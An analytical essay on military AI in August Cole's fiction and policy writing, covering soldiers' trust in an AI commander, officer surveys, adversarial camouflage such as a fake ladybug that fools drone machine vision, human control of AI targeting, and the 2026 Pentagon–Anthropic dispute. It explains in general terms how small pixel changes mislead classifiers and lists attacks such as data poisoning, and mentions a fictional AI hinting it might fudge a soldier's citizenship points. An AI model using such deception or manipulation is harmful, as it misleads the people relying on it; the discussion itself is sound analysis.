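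CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that defence researchers had focused more on making machines trustworthy, through features such as transparency and reliability, than on studying trust within human–machine teams. It concluded that such features are necessary but not enough to give people the right amount of trust. Churchill's voices might increase the soldiers' trust in it without improving its judgement.

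Sticky has another reason to go along. She is close to earning her citizenship, and Churchill has joked that it might fudge her points. When the others work out that they were bait, she keeps quiet, "taking the hint from Churchill about making it to full member", though an observer might mistake her silence for trust.

Cole (2015) had already imagined people with the final say in "ANTFARM", a story in *War Stories from the Future*, an anthology he edited. A treaty has banned military AI, so thousands of American civilians approve air strikes online. A pilot, Aaron Fung, wants to protect two Marines from an armed crowd that the civilians see as a wedding party. When their confidence in the target falls below 8 per cent, Fung uses an emergency power to lock them out and fires. The civilians then use his plane's equipment to make a swarm of bladed drones and send it after him. Thousands of humans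 are in the loop, but they are anonymous and nobody seems to answer for what they decide, and human approval doesn't help much without that accountability.

### Would soldiers follow Churchill?

A reviewer writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, who had earlier co-edited a book with a chapter by Cole, found an AI leader much harder to accept than an AI team member. The reviewer argued that soldiers follow leaders because of their presence, their charisma and a personal bond, and that soldiers also want to follow heroes. The reviewer used the myth scholar Joseph Campbell's definition of a hero as someone who has given his or her life to something bigger. An AI has no life to give, so it can't be a hero, and soldiers may not follow it. The reviewer conceded that they might follow an AI if having better judgement than a human were all that mattered.

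Cole's story partly answers this objection. Churchill says that it is not immortal, and it drives its half of the vehicle into the open while the crew's half stays in cover. But the crew have a storage drive with copies of Churchill from the past 72 hours, so it risks less than they do. In any case, the objection is a better reason to doubt that soldiers would love an AI than to doubt that they would obey it. Soldiers already obey officers they have never met who are safe in distant headquarters.

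The concession about judgement may matter more than the objection, but soldiers would need a way to know that the AI's judgement was better. Keegan can run TAMS through a room again with the targets moved, but nobody can rerun a battle to find out whether a different commander would have won it. Exercises leave out much of what makes command difficult.

Cole mostly assumes the trust that the reviewer doubts. He writes that civilians in 2039 are already devoted to virtual partners and that crews grow attached to their own Churchill's quirks, but he doesn't show this crew coming to trust theirs. The vehicle is four months old and this is their first deployment in it. The identity checks and the power to destroy Churchill give the soldiers some reason for confidence, but the main evidence of its good judgement is that its plan works, an outcome Cole chose. He may not have meant the arrangement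 as a recommendation. He told Task & Purpose that the crew "is living Black Mirror minute by minute", a reference to the television series about technology going wrong.

Real officers are less trusting than Churchill's crew. For *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) surveyed officers at the US Army and Navy war colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine randomly generated scenarios in which American forces used a new AI-enhanced technology in a war with a near-equal enemy, then rated their trust in working with the technology from 1 to 5. The scenarios varied nine of its features, such as whether it was lethal, how closely people supervised it and how often it misidentified targets. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, producing more than 800 ratings.

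The officers trusted the technology more when it was non-lethal, precise and under human supervision, and when it protected civilians and friendly troops, helped the mission and complied with international law. Their trust fell sharply when the machine acted autonomously in lethal operations. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable". A lack of oversight lowered the officers' trust even when they were told that China or Russia was adopting similar technology.

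Lushenko warns that this was a convenience sample and doesn't represent the US military. The 800 ratings also come from fewer than 100 people, so they provide less evidence than ratings from 800 people would. The officers were judging a hypothetical machine, whereas Churchill's crew have experience with theirs. Someone who rates a lethal autonomous system at 2 in a classroom might rely on it heavily after it has saved his life.

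In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. They were more willing than the older officers to work with AI, including AI that misidentified more targets, particularly when the AI contributed most to the mission. A cadet who was 20 then will be 36 in 2039, when "Automated Valor" takes place.

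## Deceiving an enemy's AI and controlling one's own

In *Left of Beep*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, Cole (2021) proposed a new American military unit to help soldiers hide from an enemy's machines. The essay opens with a short piece of fiction about a US Army platoon in Lithuania that dodges Russian artillery once a day and never stays anywhere for more than a few hours. Russian drones use machine vision to find targets for the guns. An adviser called Willie has fixed a giant fake ladybug to the turret of a Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, to fool the drones.

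The Stryker already carries purple foam mushrooms, which make it look like a civilian panel van to the drones' software. AI systems at Fort Meade, Maryland, came up with the ladybug only 24 hours earlier, and dozens of advisers across Europe have been making copies as fast as they can. A sergeant complains that it looks like a cockroach. When Willie promises that it will work, the lieutenant replies, "I trust you plenty, just not the AIs behind."

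### Why a fake ladybug might work

Machine-vision software turns an image into numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel. It combines these numbers using weights learned from labelled examples, and gives each kind of object a score. If the score for "armoured vehicle" is high enough, the drone reports one.

The simplest image classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1 and a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01, up or down according to its weight, moves the total by 1. That may be enough to make the classifier label a tank as a van, although a person would hardly see the difference. Modern networks are far more complicated, but small changes chosen this way can still mislead many of them. A ladybug on a turret has to mislead the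 classifier from different heights and angles and in bad light, so it needs large shapes and strong colours instead.

Jules Hurst explains in the Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2026) that such software is reliable only in conditions like those it was trained in. Hurst cites a Google algorithm that easily recognised vehicles on a road but made startling errors when they were flipped over. That test is from 2019, and models have improved a great deal since. But errors caused by deliberate deception are harder to fix than those caused by an odd angle, because an enemy keeps searching for whatever still fools the software.

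Russia has tried a trick similar to Cole's ladybug. In 2023 its crews began laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and a technology chief at US Central Command later said that tyres make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. But in June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit bombers, including some with tyres on them, at several Russian bases. Human pilots were watching through the drones' cameras, and a person can easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it, so a trick designed to fool software may not work against a drone with a human in the loop.

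The lieutenant has reasons to trust Willie, who carries his laptop everywhere and runs from the same artillery as the platoon. But Willie can't know much about a design that is a day old. If the lieutenant accepts the ladybug because he likes Willie, who brought it, he is still relying on the AI.

His own test is whether the Russians wipe out the company. If they do, he says, "I guess we'll know", and Willie answers that this would be data too. Survival would be weaker evidence that the ladybug works. If the guns would hit the platoon on one day in ten without it, the platoon would still have a 48 per cent chance of getting through a week unharmed. It would need 29 quiet days before the chance of such luck fell below 5 per cent, and the Russians might have updated their software by then. As a better way to find out, Cole suggests that Lithuanian intelligence capture a Russian drone, study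 its sensors and algorithms, and share the results with Willie.

### The proposed Algorithmic Warfare Group

Willie belongs to an Algorithmic Warfare Group, a unit that Cole wanted the Pentagon to create. Cole modeled it on the Asymmetric Warfare Group, which the Army had recently disbanded. That group's advisers, often former special operations soldiers, had gone out with units in Iraq and Afghanistan to help them adapt to roadside bombs, small drones and fighting in tunnels. They spoke of working "left of boom", meaning before the explosion on a timeline. Cole changed the phrase to "left of beep" because the new advisers would work against an enemy's machines.

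The group would start with about two dozen advisers and researchers on short rotations. Some would join Special Forces and Marine Raider teams in the Baltics, the Arctic and the countries around China, mostly to observe at first. They would then help ordinary infantry units, and perhaps later the Navy, experiment with what they had learned. Cole's ideal recruit is a scientist with a doctorate in AI and training in close-quarters battle. The advisers would also need a direct line to senior commanders, because they would sometimes have to tell those commanders that their troops weren't ready.

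The group's second job would be to help write rules for sharing data in wartime. A phone company or an ally may hold information that would help find a drone unit, but law, commercial interests or custom may prevent it from sharing that information. Cole thought it would be too late to negotiate this once a crisis had begun. He named Norway and Australia as natural partners.

The Pentagon does not appear to have created a unit under this name. Cole wanted to put it under the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon merged into a new office within months of his essay. A unit of two dozen people would also have been very small. The story has dozens of advisers working with companies and platoons in Europe alone, and a single American brigade has roughly 30 companies.

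The war in Ukraine supports Cole's view that forces have to adapt from the bottom up. Radio jamming stopped many small drones, so both sides began flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Troops then hung nets over roads to catch them. Engineers also gave some drones machine vision for the last part of the flight, so they could reach a target after losing contact with their operators. Better jamming thus encourages the use of machine vision, the kind of software a ladybug is meant to fool.

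But Ukrainian brigades did much of this adapting in their own workshops, with technicians who stayed with them and dealt directly with drone makers. A visiting adviser can spread good ideas between units, but a unit probably needs someone like Willie to stay with it when the enemy changes its equipment every few weeks or months.

The purple mushrooms also raise a problem that Cole doesn't discuss. The laws of war allow camouflage and decoys, but they forbid killing or wounding an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. A Stryker that passes for a van and then fires its missiles could come close to breaking that rule. If the Russians find out about the disguise, they may also set their drones to treat vans as possible Strykers, which would put Lithuanian plumbers and delivery drivers in danger.

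### The same weaknesses at home

Cole wanted the group to study where commercial AI fails, such as driverless cars that don't detect emergency vehicles, and to use similar failures against enemy sensors. American drones may well have the same weaknesses, because engineers in both countries read the same published research and may train their software on similar images. A ladybug that hides a Stryker from a Russian drone might also hide a Russian vehicle from an American one, and Russians could start working out a design from a photograph of it.

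American commanders would then have to choose between putting ladybugs on every vehicle and saving the trick for an important battle. If they used it everywhere, the enemy would quickly learn the trick and could copy it. If they saved it, their troops would go without protection until that battle. Spies face the same choice when they discover a flaw in software that both sides use.

Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, lists many other ways an enemy can attack military AI: stealing a model, poisoning its training data, fooling or blinding its sensors, cutting its data links, and physically destroying hardware. Kunertova finds that these dangers do not differ in kind from existing cyber risks, and that people remain the most vulnerable part of the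 system. But as military AI becomes more complex, its operators will find it harder to tell an enemy attack from an ordinary malfunction; a drone crew that misses three Strykers in a row, for example, may blame the weather rather than an attack.

The two sides won't be equally vulnerable. A drone that also senses heat or uses radar is harder to fool, since a foam ladybug does little to hide a hot engine, but extra sensors add cost and weight. The side that relies more on AI also has more to lose when the AI fails. Cole expects American commanders to rely on it a lot, so his group ought to spend as much time in exercises attacking American systems as Russian ones. His proposal leaves room for this, but it puts deceiving the enemy first.

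### AI from intelligence gathering to weapons

Cole looked more closely at the use of AI by one's own side in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Planning and Operations* (2024), a paper for PRIO, the Oslo institute, written with Don Howard, Robert Latiff, George Lucas, Gregory Reichberg and Kaushik Roy. The paper divides military operations into intelligence gathering, command and control, and weapon operations, and considers the technical and ethical problems of using AI in each. This is a useful correction to the public debate, which is mostly about weapons, because a mistake in intelligence gathering can get someone killed when a weapon is used.

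In intelligence gathering, AI can sort through far more material than people can. Hurst describes software that would let an analyst ask for every T-72 tank in satellite images taken within 20 miles of a city over the past year. The technical weakness is the data. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns that combat data is scarce, and that sensor coverage and enemy deception can skew it. Biased data also creates an ethical problem. Fisher (2021), Cole's colleague on PRIO's *Warring with Machines* project, wrote a sympathetic response to his essay, *Giant Fake Ladybugs on Tanks?*, which pointed out that such data has already produced AI systems that treat people differently by race and gender. In a war, such a system might be more likely to mark some groups of civilians as fighters.

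Even fairly accurate software can produce a dangerous list of targets. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 vehicles in a set of images are rocket launchers. The software finds nine of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles, so its list contains nine launchers and about 50 harmless vehicles. The list would save an analyst a great deal of time, but a drone that attacked everything on it would mostly kill people in harmless vehicles.

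In command and control, AI can combine reports and suggest plans. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physics, such as where a shell will land, from predictions about people. Nobody has an accurate model of what an enemy commander will do, and more computing power won't remove that uncertainty. Language models can also invent convincing reasons for bad advice. IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, warns in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems could recommend actions that lead to unintended escalation. Their use is ethically difficult because an officer may have to answer for a plan without being able to check the reasoning behind it.

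At the weapons stage, AI can guide a drone to its target or choose the target itself. Hurst gives the example of a naval mine that uses software to tell warships from civilian vessels. Testers can't predict its error rate in all conditions, and the mine won't detect its own mistakes. A driver who hits a pedestrian stops, but a machine may carry on unless someone has trained it to recognise what went wrong. The ethical problem is worst at this stage because the victims may be dead before anyone who could be held responsible knows there was a decision to make.

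SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that forces use autonomous weapons only when carrying out a mission, but use AI that supports decisions throughout targeting. It adds that the distinction can blur depending on how forces use the two. An officer who approves each recommended strike within two seconds is formally in the loop, but the result may differ little from what an autonomous weapon would have done.

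### Responsibility when decisions speed up

The PRIO project on which Cole and his co-authors worked approaches human responsibility through virtue ethics, which concerns the character and habits that help people act well. An officer who approves strikes with an AI system would need the patience to question a recommendation and the courage to reject it in front of a hurried commander. In *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use*, Reichberg and Syse (2024) distinguish machines that advise people from machines that make the decision themselves. This sensible distinction can weaken under time pressure, such as when an officer has five minutes to choose among ten AI-generated plans and therefore only 30 seconds to consider each.

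Kunertova also warns that time pressure can harm people's thinking, and recommends that NATO delegate some command authority in advance for when there is no time to ask. Commanders would then make the important decision earlier, when they set the rules. They could limit an AI system to a particular area, a few hours or one type of target, and would be responsible for those limits. This is more realistic than expecting someone to judge every attack in a second or two. But rules written in advance can't cover everything that might happen, such as a school bus driving into the area an hour later.

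The phrase "meaningful human control", popular in debates about military AI, does not specify how much a person has to do. According to PRIO (2025), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic wants human oversight to be tied to specific ethical and operational goals. For example, if the goal is to protect civilians, the person needs enough time and information to recognise them. An officer's signature might be enough if the goal is to have somebody to hold responsible, though it would be unfair to blame him for something he had no real chance to prevent.

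*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in which an AI system and human planners each built courses of action, the options from which a commander chooses. The AI took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of its solutions were rated viable and tactically valid, meaning roughly that they could work with the available fuel and forces. The human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their solutions met that standard.

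These numbers are impressive, but the contest wasn't quite even, because the company behind the best-scoring tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material before the software received the problem. The trial was also part of a two-week sprint, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. A viable plan can have enough fuel and still fail to beat an enemy who reacts to it, or fail to spare civilians.

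The trial also doesn't show that the whole decision has to speed up. If building the options takes 19 minutes of a two-hour process, cutting that step to one minute shortens the process by only 15 per cent. The commander could spend the 18 minutes saved on checking the plan, and would then have more control than before. The danger comes from competition, because a commander who expects the enemy to use the same software may decide that he can't spare those 18 minutes, and the enemy may reason the same way.

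Armed forces are moving in this direction. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and offers commanders options within seconds. People still choose the targets. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, sees similar speed gains from COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool, but worries about opaque reasoning and the loss of human judgement.

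Richards and Arrington would use AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, but largely keep the part that coordinates the information and is responsible for it. They want the Pentagon to try this in one headquarters first, and to keep some spare people because a small staff might not cope if it lost its network or a section chief during a crisis. This seems better than asking a few tired officers to approve whatever appears on their screens. But the officers who are responsible for plans today learned to judge them by writing plans themselves, and their successors may get less practice.

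### Whether ethical use brings an advantage

Cole and colleagues argue that the ethical use of AI gives a military advantage "through alliances, sustainable usage, and effective private-sector interaction". The argument about alliances is plausible, because a government is more likely to share its data, or to let American drones fly from its territory, if it doesn't expect a scandal to result. Sustainable use presumably means that a force can keep using a system for years because soldiers, courts and voters accept it. Lushenko's survey offers some support for that, since the officers in it trusted AI more when it protected civilians and complied with international law.

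The more ethical side will not necessarily win. An enemy that skips safeguards may field a weapon sooner, and allies who need American protection may tolerate conduct they dislike. The Atlantic Council's *Cole publishes with the Peace Research Institute Oslo on AI* (2024) quotes Cole as expecting that nations and non-state groups that adopt AI will find "technological asymmetries which can be turned into advantages". Adopting AI is enough to gain that kind of advantage, however the adopter behaves.

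The claim about private companies was tested in 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass spying on Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

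The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reported that a California judge had found no meaningful threat to national security and had called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has since asked the court to reconsider, saying the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

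Both sides have a reasonable case. An elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how its forces fight. A commander also can't easily make plans that depend on software whose maker may forbid a use that the law allows. On the other hand, a limit to "lawful" uses still permits a great deal, since American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and a company that knows its model's flaws may have good reason to keep the model out of such weapons.

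Cole and colleagues could point out that the Pentagon lost a leading supplier and spent months in court over the quarrel, which is what they would expect when a military and a company can't agree on ethics. But keeping its limits did Anthropic serious harm, and the Pentagon had alternatives. In August 2026 it added a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT to its own AI platform. A refusal gives the Pentagon a strong practical reason to change its terms only if most companies that make good models refuse the same things. If those companies instead drop their limits to keep their contracts, the Pentagon will work smoothly with the private sector without using AI any more ethically.
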